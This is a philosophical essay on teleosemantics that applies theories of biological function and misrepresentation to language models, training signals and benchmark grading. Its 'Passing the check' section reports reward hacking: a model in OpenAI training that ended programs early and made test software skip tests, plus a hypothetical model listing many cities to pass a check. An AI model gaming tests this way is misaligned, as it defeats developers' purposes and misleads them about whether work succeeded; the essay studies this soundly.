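Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, gives a human example. She falls on the way out of her house because an optical illusion makes the twelve steps look like ten. Her eyes and brain are working properly, but she has misrepresented the number of steps. If a sudden neural accident had given her double vision, she would have misrepresented the steps because of a malfunction. If she had seen them correctly but fallen because of arthritis, there would have been a malfunction but no misrepresentation.

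The philosopher John Haugeland denied that biology can distinguish mistakes from malfunctions. He imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous where the birds live. A healthy bird rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland held that we have no grounds for saying the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can't mean anything beyond what normally triggers it. Toribio replies that the bird uses yellow as a sign of poison and behaves as if its surroundings were the same as in the past. This time they differ, so the bird has made a mistake without malfunctioning. Her reply works if the bird's state represents poison, but Haugeland could insist that it represents yellow, in which case the bird was right.

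Toribio argues that theories based on biological function can explain the bird's mistake, which she calls mindless misrepresentation, but have not explained another kind of error. For example, Joe, a trained logician, knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell him he should have known better, but it would be silly to do this with the bird.

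### Fly, food or speck?

Natural selection favoured the frog's mechanism because it responded to small, dark, moving things, which let the frog catch them and feed itself. All of these effects helped, so we cannot tell from selection alone which of them fixes what X represents. The same is true of other traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an antelope population in which an altered form of haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let the animals climb higher, where they found better pasture and grew healthier. We could call any of these effects the function of the haemoglobin.

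Millikan's rule that we should use the most general description that explains how a trait works helps with some such choices. In an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, fruit flies that live in great heat for many generations evolve thicker skins, which would also protect them from cold. She therefore says that the skin's function is insulation. But the rule doesn't clearly decide between food and speck, which belong to different steps of the same explanation.

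Neander's answer, developed in later work, depends on the system that produces X. On her view, a perceptual state represents what that system has the function of responding to. A frog's eye can detect that something is small, dark and moving, but it can't detect nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So X represents something small, dark and moving. The visual system also responds to the image on the retina, so this reasoning alone would not exclude the image as what X represents. Neander excludes it because responding to the image was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

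On Millikan's theory, a healthy frog misrepresents every time it snaps at a pellet, whereas on Neander's it never does, because the pellet is small, dark and moving, as the frog represents it to be. Some frogs with brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, and both theories would count these as cases of misrepresentation.

Millikan and Neander also disagree about which conditions matter. Millikan needs the conditions in which using X fed the frog, including the presence of food. Neander needs the conditions in which the visual system responded to small, dark, moving things, such as adequate light and a clear view. On her theory, a healthy frog could still misrepresent if, for example, strange lighting made something large and pale look small and dark.

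The philosopher Paul Pietroski devised a case that seems to favour Neander. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a state, B, that red things cause. They enjoy being in B, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise. By luck, this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Neander can say that B represents red, but Millikan has to say that it represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would happily join a group of them if you planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts this implication of her view. She asks how a tortoise could think about food if a state can represent only the properties that cause it, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

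Millikan's theory may also make X represent too much. The frog would not have benefited from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the theory seems to imply that X represents uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system receives no information about infections or crows, so it cannot have the function of producing states that match them. This seems reasonable, but it appeals to the system that produces X, as Neander did.

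Bergman suggests accepting both answers. On his view, a state is correct to the extent that the present occasion resembles the ancestral successes. When the frog snaps at the pellet, a speck is present, as it was in those successes, but the speck is not an insect, so X is correct in one respect and mistaken in another. This may be the best description of the frog, but anyone counting its errors still has to decide which respect to judge them by.

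Bergman also notices a stranger candidate, similar to Kripke's quus. Every ancestral success also fits the pattern "an insect before a certain future date, or a pellet after it, if a kind researcher then feeds the frog". If this pattern fixed what X represents, snapping at pellets after that date would be correct. Bergman replies that the resemblance must be natural, and that philosophers need to distinguish natural from contrived resemblance anyway. That may be fair, but the distinction doesn't come from selection history.

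### Shorter histories

A theory that relied only on evolution would explain little about most human beliefs, such as beliefs about bus timetables. Many defenders of teleosemantics therefore allow learning to create functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Shea's version, from his 2018 book, requires that a system produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely qualifies. The outcome must also have been stabilized by natural selection, by learning, or by its contribution to the system's own survival. Shea calls these task functions.

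He adds that the system must achieve the outcome through inner components that stand in a useful relation to the world, for instance by correlating with something in it. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever when a light is on, because pressing it then delivers food. The food stabilizes the behaviour, and the rat's past success is explained in part by the condition that someone had filled the feeder. If the feeder is empty today, the rat's state may be false even though the rat is healthy.

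This explains learning better than Dretske's lessons did, because it can answer Fodor's objection about the cow. On Shea's view, a state does not represent a cause that did nothing to stabilize the behaviour just because that cause would have triggered the state. The rat also doesn't need a teacher who intends it to learn something. But learning does not remove the indeterminacy, because the rat's state might still represent either the light or the food. Some critics also argue that Shea's requirements are too weak, because systems that don't represent anything can meet them.

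### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident and forming an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On a historical theory, his heart does not have the function of pumping and his brain states represent nothing, so he would not be making a mistake if he said that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

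Millikan accepts this about a similar copy of her reader. She compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. In the real world, nothing as complicated as a person arises without a history of selection, so we are used to inferring functions from appearances, and we go wrong in this imaginary case. Papineau replies instead that the theory is about what representation is in the actual world, so it would not matter if a merely possible Swampman had beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that this reply gives up on saying what representation really consists in.

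It is easier to accept that Swampman's heart has no function than that he has no thoughts. Many philosophers hold that he would be conscious, because his brain is exactly like Davidson's. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a representation that could be mistaken.

### Functions without a past

Some philosophers have tried to define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation, on the model of a body that keeps its temperature steady. On his account, a system that produces representations must be disposed to change them when they don't match the world. Swampman would have functions on either theory.

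*The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) argues that ahistorical teleosemantic theories face a dilemma because they depend on what a system is disposed to do. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still soluble because it would dissolve under standard conditions. We therefore have to say whether a representing system's dispositions depend on its actual circumstances or on standard ones.

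Suppose functions depend on actual circumstances. A blindfolded person's visual system would not correct its states if they failed to match the world, so on Schroeder's theory those states would represent nothing. But people can still have visual images and hallucinations in the dark. On Nanay's theory, an animal that is seriously injured or has no chance of breeding might lose the representations that guide its actions, because nothing it did would increase its fitness. The theory would then imply that the animal no longer acts, although it plainly does.

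If the dispositions depend instead on standard conditions, we need a ceteris paribus clause that excludes blindfolds, injuries and darkness. Hundertmark argues that the natural way to specify these conditions is to say that the eyes, muscles and surroundings are as they were "designed" to be. In biology, "designed" refers to natural selection, so the theory depends on history after all.

A defender could try to specify standard conditions differently, for instance as those usual for the species, but this would bring back Millikan's problem about sending the other mice into space. A defender could also base functions on what traits of a given type regularly do, rather than on what one animal's trait is disposed to do. But this option faces an objection that Nanay himself raises against historical theories, that there is no way to say which traits belong to the same type without circularity.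 Millikan would answer that hearts belong to the same type because of copying and descent, whether or not they can pump, but she can give this answer only because her theory appeals to history.

### History and the three circles

Millikan defines Normal conditions by what helped ancestors to survive, not by whether the present system is correct, so her definition is not circular in the definitional sense. A diseased heart, for example, can fail in Normal conditions. But for Millikan the presence of food is one of the Normal conditions for using X, so X cannot be false when they all hold. This matches Fodor's result about beliefs that arise normally, although here it follows from her account of what X represents. An observer can avoid this result by defining Normal surroundings more narrowly, as good light and a clear view, and then asking how often the healthy frog snaps at something inedible.

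How well an appeal to history avoids circular evidence depends on the available records. A breeder's notes could establish that people bred collies to herd sheep, however a particular collie behaves around sheep. No such records exist for ancestral frogs. Biologists can use fossils and compare related species, but they also infer a trait's function from what it does well now. Millikan thinks such inferences are reliable because, in our world, complicated abilities always have a suitable history. Even so, if we infer a trait's function from its successes, we can't then cite those successes as independent evidence that it performs its function.

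Historical theories have a good chance of avoiding reductive circularity because natural selection does not presuppose meaning or belief. The risk of circularity comes from indeterminacy, because someone has to choose whether the frog's internal state represents food or a speck. In some early discussions, philosophers assumed that the state must represent food or a fly, since otherwise the frog could not misrepresent anything. This uses a judgment about the frog's errors to settle what the state represents, when the theory was supposed to use what the state represents to identify the errors.

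## What training gives a language model the function of doing

If functions come from a history of selection, a language model's functions should be among the easier ones to identify. Developers can keep the texts it learned to predict, the ratings people gave its replies and the programs that graded its answers, whereas nobody recorded which specks fed the ancestors of today's frogs. But training selects for several things, and these sometimes require different answers to the same question.

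At least five functions could supply the standard for a model's answers:

- predicting text
- winning raters' approval
- passing automatic checks
- doing what the developer's published specification intends (OpenAI's Model Spec is an example of such a document)
- serving the user's purpose

Training directly rewards prediction, approval and passing checks. People write the specification, and users have their own purposes, but training selects for behavior that fits either one only to the extent that it rewards that behavior.

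### One answer, five verdicts

Suppose a user plainly asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". Suppose also that the sentence "The capital of Australia is" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus (the body of text used in training), and continues with "Sydney" 700 times and "Canberra" 300 times. During next-token training, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of q and "Canberra" the rest, its average penalty is:

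L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is about 0.61. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 would have an average penalty of about 3.23, more than five times as high. So a model that gives the misconception a probability of 0.7 has not failed at prediction, whether sampling then draws "Sydney" or "Canberra". The standard for prediction applies to the model's probabilities, so a single answer can't violate it.

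Good prediction may still require keeping track of which sources are likely to be right. Suppose 200 of the sentences come from reference works, and 190 of those have "Canberra", while the other 800 come from online chat, and 690 of those have "Sydney". The best predictor gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 in a reference work and "Sydney" about 0.86 in a chat. It distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones, but its training rewards it just as much for predicting the text of the unreliable ones.

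Next, the developer asks people to compare the two answers, and 60% prefer "Sydney". In common methods of training on such preferences, a setting β controls how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. With only these two answers to choose between, and on the usual statistical model of how raters choose, training aims at these odds:

new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The old odds of "Sydney" are 7 to 3, and the raters' odds are 6 to 4, or 1.5. If β is 0.1, the new odds are 7/3 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 135 to 1, so the model outputs "Sydney" more than 99% of the time, although only 60% of the raters made that mistake. Outputting "Sydney" fulfils the function that the ratings selected, and outputting "Canberra" would be a failure to fulfil it.

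An automatic check compares the reply with a stored answer, so "Sydney" fails if the stored answer is "Canberra" but passes if whoever compiled the answers made the same mistake as the raters. The specification presumably requires true answers to plain questions, so "Sydney" fails by that standard whatever the raters thought. Whether it serves the user depends on why the user asked. It wouldn't help someone who wants to visit the parliament, but it might suit someone collecting wrong answers for a quiz, and both could type the same question.

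### Tracking the world in order to predict

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training to natural selection. Training keeps the weights (the model's internal numbers) that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals breed. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the error. But they think this difference doesn't matter to the theory of functions, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between "normal versus abnormal pursuit" of it.

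This defines normality without mentioning truth. But if the goal is to reduce prediction error, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 is pursuing it normally. To get a standard of truth, Goldstein and Levinstein must also claim that representing the world is a means to predicting text. For example, a model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. Training might then select for states that track the world, just as frogs' need to eat selected for states that track flies.

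Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the board or the rules. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to identify whether each square was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a powerful enough probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations, the researchers also altered the activations directly. The model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, which suggests that it was using those activations to predict moves.

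Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) draw on the same experiment in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Part of their argument is that people can describe one situation in a vast number of ways, so a model needs less storage to track the situation than to memorize the descriptions. They add that next-token training probably produces internal states that track situations only in limited domains, and that Othello is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed.

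The Othello experiment is also favourable because the moves in the game records obey the rules, so a model can't predict them well without predicting legal moves. In the corpus about Australia, some of what people write is false. If players in 70% of the Othello records had made the same illegal move, training would have rewarded the model for predicting it. The experiment is good evidence that prediction can select for a state that tracks a board, but it doesn't show whether the board or the record sets the standard when they disagree.

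### Warsaw and Kraków

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reaches a similar difficulty from a different theory. On this theory, a state can represent something by having a matching structure, as a map's layout matches a city's. A match alone is not enough, because matches are everywhere. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. We would learn nothing about the frog's mind from this coincidence. The system also has to exploit the match, which means that its processing has to respond to the internal structure and its success has to depend on how well that structure fits the world.

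One of his examples is a finding by other researchers that colour words produce patterns of activation in language models whose similarities partly mirror those between the colours. The patterns for "violet" and "turquoise", for example, differ in roughly the way the colours do. But people's use of colour words also mirrors the similarities between colours. The model might be exploiting a match with how people use the words, in which case the match with the colours is a by-product.

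Williams finds better evidence of exploitation in an experiment on capital cities by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector (a list of numbers) to its activations, which changed the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and the vector tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". It had no effect in 37% of cases. So at least sometimes, the model's processing responds to an internal relation that corresponds to the relation between a country and its capital.

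We still have to decide what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw". That answer is a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, and a success if its task is to predict what people write. The processing is the same either way, so we could not determine the model's task by examining it.

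Williams looks to the model's training history to determine its function. Next-token training doesn't penalize the most likely continuation for being false, so it doesn't select against the disposition to produce it. Training on ratings is different because people choose between replies based on the replies' meaning.

### What the judges believe

Coelho Mollo and Millière make their strongest case with a simplified example of this kind of training. Judges rank replies solely by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain, and the developer then makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training keeps certain internal states *because* they carry information about the world that helps to produce true replies, and that those states therefore acquire the function of carrying that information. A model trained this way may still give wrong answers,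 which count as failures because of its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim to subjects on which the judges' preferences emphasized accuracy.

But judges can rank replies only by what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes that models trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects their representations toward human beliefs, as people express them in texts and annotations. The paper adds that a system can have abilities that matter in the world, such as understanding, without having states directed at the world.

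We can compare the two views on questions that the judges get wrong. Suppose the judges rank replies to 100 questions and are right about 90 of them. A model that always gives the answer the judges believe wins all 100 comparisons, while one that always gives the true answer wins 90. On the other ten questions, training selects against the true answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that occasional mistakes by the judges do not change the function, since Millikan holds that a frog's state represents food even if most of the specks around today are pellets. But a pellet never fed a frog, so the successes that explain why the frog's mechanism exists all involved food. In the model's training, a false answer that the judges approve earns the same reward as a true one. We have to mention the judges' beliefs to explain all 100 rewards, whereas the truth of the answers helps to explain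 only 90 of them.

This does not show that the model's states represent only the judges' beliefs. In those 90 cases, the judges believed the answer partly because it was true, so the facts and the beliefs are both part of the explanation, much as the speck and the food are in the frog's case. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand that a scientific theory of representation remove this sort of indeterminacy. That may be right for explaining how a model works, but an evaluator still has to decide how to mark the other ten answers.

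The choice of function can matter a good deal to the people a system evaluates. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a bank that rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores matched those of human assessors. Suppose the assessors had always underrated people who moved house often, as Lucie has. Her score may be right if SmartCredit's function is to match the assessors, but it is too low if the program's function is to measure creditworthiness.

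Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for the purpose of such a system: the designers' intentions, whatever helps the system to survive, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. They don't choose between them, but propose to be guided by which purpose would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge. One worry is that this would tend to favour purposes that make the outputs true. An evaluator who used the proposal to set a standard of error would then risk getting a low error rate because of the standard chosen.

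### The circle in the ratings

All three kinds of circularity can return when ratings select the function. The circularity is definitional if we define a correct answer as one that the raters approve, because then neither the raters nor a model that agrees with them can be wrong.

Developers are more likely to run into evidential circularity by grading the finished model with the same raters or with others who share their beliefs. The model that always agrees with the raters would then score 100 out of 100, even though ten of its answers are false. Graded against an encyclopedia, it would score 90. Adding more raters would not reveal the false answers if all the raters had learned the same misconception.

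Explaining the meaning of a model's states by the raters' beliefs risks reductive circularity, because those beliefs already have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model depends on people in this way, but they compare it to most people's knowledge of enriched uranium. Few people have had contact with it, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Similarly, a model's states could be about uranium in their own right even if people's words made them so. Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking whether the states have meaning independently of anyone interpreting them, not how meaning began. The comparison answers the reductive charge, but it gives no reason to trust the ratings, because someone who learns about uranium from other people also picks up their mistakes.

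### Does the theory assume what it explains?

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) makes a broader charge of circularity. Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have states that it uses according to what they are about, and argues that the main theories of mind all start with a system that already has them. Wu agrees that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but argues that teleosemantics is still circular. On this view, a state can have content only if it belongs to a system that already uses such states "as guiding representations", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

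We can test the charge by describing Othello-GPT without any words for meaning. Some of its activations vary with the position on the board, and they cause later layers to make certain moves more probable. Those moves often included the ones in the training records, so training kept the weights responsible. This description covers how the activations are used and how the weights were selected, without saying that anything represents anything. A defender of teleosemantics can therefore say that the activations guide the model's output, and leave out Wu's "as representations".

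So the charge of circularity seems to fail here, but Wu has identified a gap, because the description leaves open how complicated the use must be before the activations count as representing the board. Wu also sets a higher standard than teleosemantics does, requiring that a misrepresentation count as a failure within the system's own organization and not just to an outside observer. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets doesn't obviously meet this requirement, and neither does Othello-GPT.

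The charge is stronger against a theory that relies on ratings. Such a theory starts from the raters' beliefs, which already have content, so it can't explain how anything first came to have content.

### Identical models with different pasts

Coelho Mollo and Millière also adapt the story of Swampman. Suppose someone sets an untrained model's weights at random and, by an extraordinary coincidence, they match those of a fully trained model. The two models behave identically, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say the random one has no functions, so there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. In a variant, a model trained only on prediction happens to end up with the same weights as one that also learned from ratings. It has whatever functions prediction gave it, but none that the other model got from ratings.

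All of these models could output "Sydney" through the same calculations, yet only some would be in error. No test of their answers or measurement of their activations could distinguish them, so an evaluator would need the training records. Outsiders usually have only a small part of these records and must infer a model's function from what it does well, which puts them in the same evidential circle as biologists studying animals.

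### Words that already have a meaning

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that training gives a model's inner states content. A model could become very good at predicting texts in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so prediction alone doesn't seem to connect a model with the world. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if training on ratings made the difference, because it is a relatively marginal part of training and models produce impressive text without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how skilled a system is and whether its inner states have content are separate matters. Many simple animals have meaningful inner states, and a small change in training could introduce a new standard of correctness without improving performance much.

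Grindrod proposes looking instead at the language the model uses. He adapts an account by the philosopher Gareth Evans, on which a community shares a body of information associated with each name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to the information, while consumers only use the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Some of the information may be false and still be about Aristotle. On Grindrod's view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses, so its sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a false statement about Australia even if the model has no beliefs about the place.

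Grindrod reaches the same result through Millikan's theory of language, which holds that words survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. A word is meaningful on a particular occasion if this usefulness helps to explain why it appeared. It doesn't explain why a word appears when an ant happens to trace one in the sand, and it explains little about the output of a very simple program that picks each word based only on the one before. Grindrod argues that a large model has learned the factors that led people to use a word, so those factors help to explain why the model outputs it. He admits that, unlike in the human case, this explanation depends on an analysis of vast amounts of text.

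If Grindrod is right, we can call the answer "Sydney" false by the outside standard without settling what training selected for. But it does not follow that the model misrepresents Australia, and Grindrod doubts that models have the kind of inner content that misrepresentation would require.

### Passing the check

Automatic checks avoid some of the problems with ratings. A program that computes 68 + 57 will reject 115 even if every rater believes it is correct. A developer can therefore train a model on mathematics and programming without asking anyone whether each answer is right.

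Someone still has to write the check, and it covers a limited number of cases. If every test uses numbers below 57, a model that computes quus passes as easily as one that adds. A program that only stores the expected answers to ten tests passes those tests too. Audits of benchmarks have also found faulty tests.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a reward in a way that defeats the developer's purpose in offering it. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about capitals with a check that passes any reply containing the name stored as the answer. The model passes 80% of the time by naming one city, and 99% by listing every large city in the country. Training will favour the lists because the check selects for including the right name somewhere in the reply, although the developer wanted a model that knows capitals.

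*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga, Gao et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI was training a model to write code that passed tests. The model learned to end the program before all the tests had run and still receive the reward. It also learned to make the testing software skip tests. Both tricks became widespread during the training run.

On the historical theory, it is hard to call these tricks malfunctions, because they earned rewards and the rewards explain why the model kept using them. Similarly, if a researcher fed every frog that snapped at a pellet, then after enough generations, snapping at pellets would be part of what the frog's mechanism is for. The model's earlier rewards for writing working code don't make the tricks any easier to call malfunctions. Philosophers who count only recent selection, and so say that a penguin's flippers are for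 swimming rather than flying, would have to say that the model's function changed during training.

We call the tricks "hacks" because we know what the developer wanted. The developer's intention separates the intended function from the selected one, and it is a perfectly good standard for deciding whether the model is fit to use. Like the intentions of Dretske's teacher, however, it can't form part of a theory meant to explain meaning. It also takes some judgement to apply. The developer may never have considered whether a reply that names the capital and then mentions two other cities should pass. (Evaluators face a related choice when they decide how to score a run in which a model cheats.)

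### Faults in the servers

In a plain malfunction, something fails to do a job that nobody disputes. Anthropic (2025), in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, described three faults that had intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse that August and early September:

- From 5 August, the company's system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. After a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, the figure reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
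- On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on some servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so that a user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. It also caused obvious errors in computer code.
- On the same day, engineers changed the code that selects each token. This exposed a hidden bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. A step that was supposed to find the most probable tokens quickly sometimes returned the wrong ones.

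Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the ordinary variation in feedback. By late August the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough for it to investigate. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the reports looked inconsistent because the faults produced different symptoms on different systems.

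The table compares such a fault with the two earlier examples. The assumptions are that the user wants to know the capital, that 60% of raters prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", and that the check tests for the word "Canberra". Since prediction concerns probabilities, the top row shows whether a good predictor would assign the output a high probability.

| Function | "Sydney" | A list of twenty cities, including Canberra | A Thai greeting instead of a city |
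|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicting text** | Likely | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| **Winning approval** | Succeeds | Probably fails | Fails |
| **Passing the check** | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| **Following the specification** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Serving the user** | Fails | Fails | Fails |

We can see that something is wrong with the Thai greeting without choosing between the five functions. The misrouted requests are less simple, because the servers that received them may have been working just as their configuration required. The fault lay in sending those servers requests that Anthropic meant for others, so we have to know what the company intended to identify it.

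Users suspected a fault because the answers seemed worse. Engineers could confirm the compiler bug without checking whether any answer was true, by comparing the fast method of finding the most probable tokens with an exact calculation on the same numbers. If the bug had removed "Sydney" from the list of likely tokens and so caused the model to output the correct answer, "Canberra", the compiler would still have been at fault.

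## Answer keys, scoring rules and benchmark audits

Engineers could confirm the compiler bug without knowing any country's capital, but they need the right answers to measure how often a model gets capitals wrong. A benchmark provides these answers. It is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which contains reference answers or tests that replace them. Someone enters "Canberra" in the key as Australia's capital before running any model, and a model that outputs "Sydney" fails, regardless of how its developer trained it.

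This avoids definitional circularity, because the key doesn't mention the model's output. But the people and programs that produce keys make mistakes too, and someone still has to decide whether a reply matches the key. The judgements that a benchmark is meant to test can therefore return through the key, the scoring rule or the choice of questions. (A key also leaves open which prompts and other background conditions bring out what a model can do.)

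### Where the answers come from

FrontierMath is a benchmark of mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians write and vet the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and it earns one point if the answer is correct.

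This kind of scoring does not catch mistakes in the expert's own answer. Only the few other experts in the field could find them, and they would need hours for each problem. A model may also become better than the expert at some problems, in which case a mismatch with the key is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong.

Agreement among ordinary people is another source. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and asked 117 people to rate the possible answers on a sliding scale. On average, people's responses agreed with the benchmark's label 69.7% of the time. In a task that involved telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected by chance. The answer key labels one remark, "There's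 nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69.4 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. Part of the gap may come from converting slider positions into answers, but that would hardly explain a remark most people placed on the other side of the scale.

If we want to know whether people would find a remark supportive, their reactions are the standard, and a label that most people reject is a bad label. Agreement about Australia's capital is only evidence of which city it is. In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred "Sydney", so an answer key based on the majority would have been wrong. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that a single correct label is misguided for subjective questions, and that researchers should instead compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. They don't extend this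 argument to mathematics or programming.

Programming benchmarks often use software tests. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix faults that programmers have already reported and fixed in public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a model's fix has to pass both tests that the original code failed and tests that it passed. The tests run in the same way for every model, whatever anyone thinks of its code. But they came with one programmer's fix, so they depend on that programmer's view of what fixing the fault involved.

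Grading formal proofs relies on fewer assumptions. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or model can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step, so a model being tested can't persuade the checker to accept an invalid proof. The remaining risk is that the Lean statement differs from the problem people meant. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone forgets to write "greater than 2", a model can refute the statement by pointing out that 2 is not the sum of two primes. That proof would be valid but wouldn't settle the conjecture. Epoch AI assembled 68 unsolved problems for a benchmark checked by Lean, and 50 already had Lean statements from a Google project. Epoch AI directed an AI system to write the other 18, so a model helped decide what the tested models had to prove. Epoch AI warned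 that these 18 statements might contain errors.

Some problems can be graded without a stored answer. For example, we can check a proposed factor of a huge number by division without already knowing any of its factors. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, each included only if a computer can verify a solution. Because nobody knows the answers, there is no answer key to contain errors, but the checking program could still contain a mistake. Few questions outside mathematics have solutions that are this much easier to check than to find.

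### Another model as judge

Even a perfect key is not enough to score free-text replies. A program that looks for "1/2" will reject "0.5" and "one half", so evaluators often give a second model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask it whether the reply is correct.

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested this arrangement on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. They set aside the problems that such a judge could not fairly mark, and had two judges, the benchmark's original Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, grade five models' answers to the remaining 4,181. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the models' ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. On the hardest problems, the two judges' scores for one model differed by 12 percentage points.

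The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these. After excluding cases where the problem or the answer key was at fault, they found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. It had usually treated equal expressions as different. In one problem, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The mathematicians proved that the two are always equal, but Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because only one of the expressions involved rounding.

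In 11 of the 100 sampled cases the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, so a better judge would not have fixed everything. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1) and the same pairs reversed. But (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85, and GPT-5 had given a general formula that covers it. GPT-5 mini marked the formula wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge, which is weaker at mathematics, accepted the formula.

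The evaluator therefore has to decide whether a judge may overrule the answer key. A judge that always defers to the key repeats its mistakes, but one that may overrule it relies on its own mathematics and will tend to approve answers from models that make the same mistakes as it does. The mathematicians themselves consulted a group of models to settle the hard cases, including GPT-5, whose answers they were checking. That matters little here, because people can follow a short proof whoever suggests it. It would matter a good deal if the mathematicians had to accept the models' answer without being able to check it.

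The study also could not find answers about which both judges were wrong in the same way, because the mathematicians looked only at disagreements.

### When it pays to abstain

Another Omni-MATH problem asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure was missing from the dataset. GPT-5 pointed this out and asked for the figure. Omni-Judge marked the reply as incorrect because the reference answer was 23, whereas a guessed number might have been marked correct.

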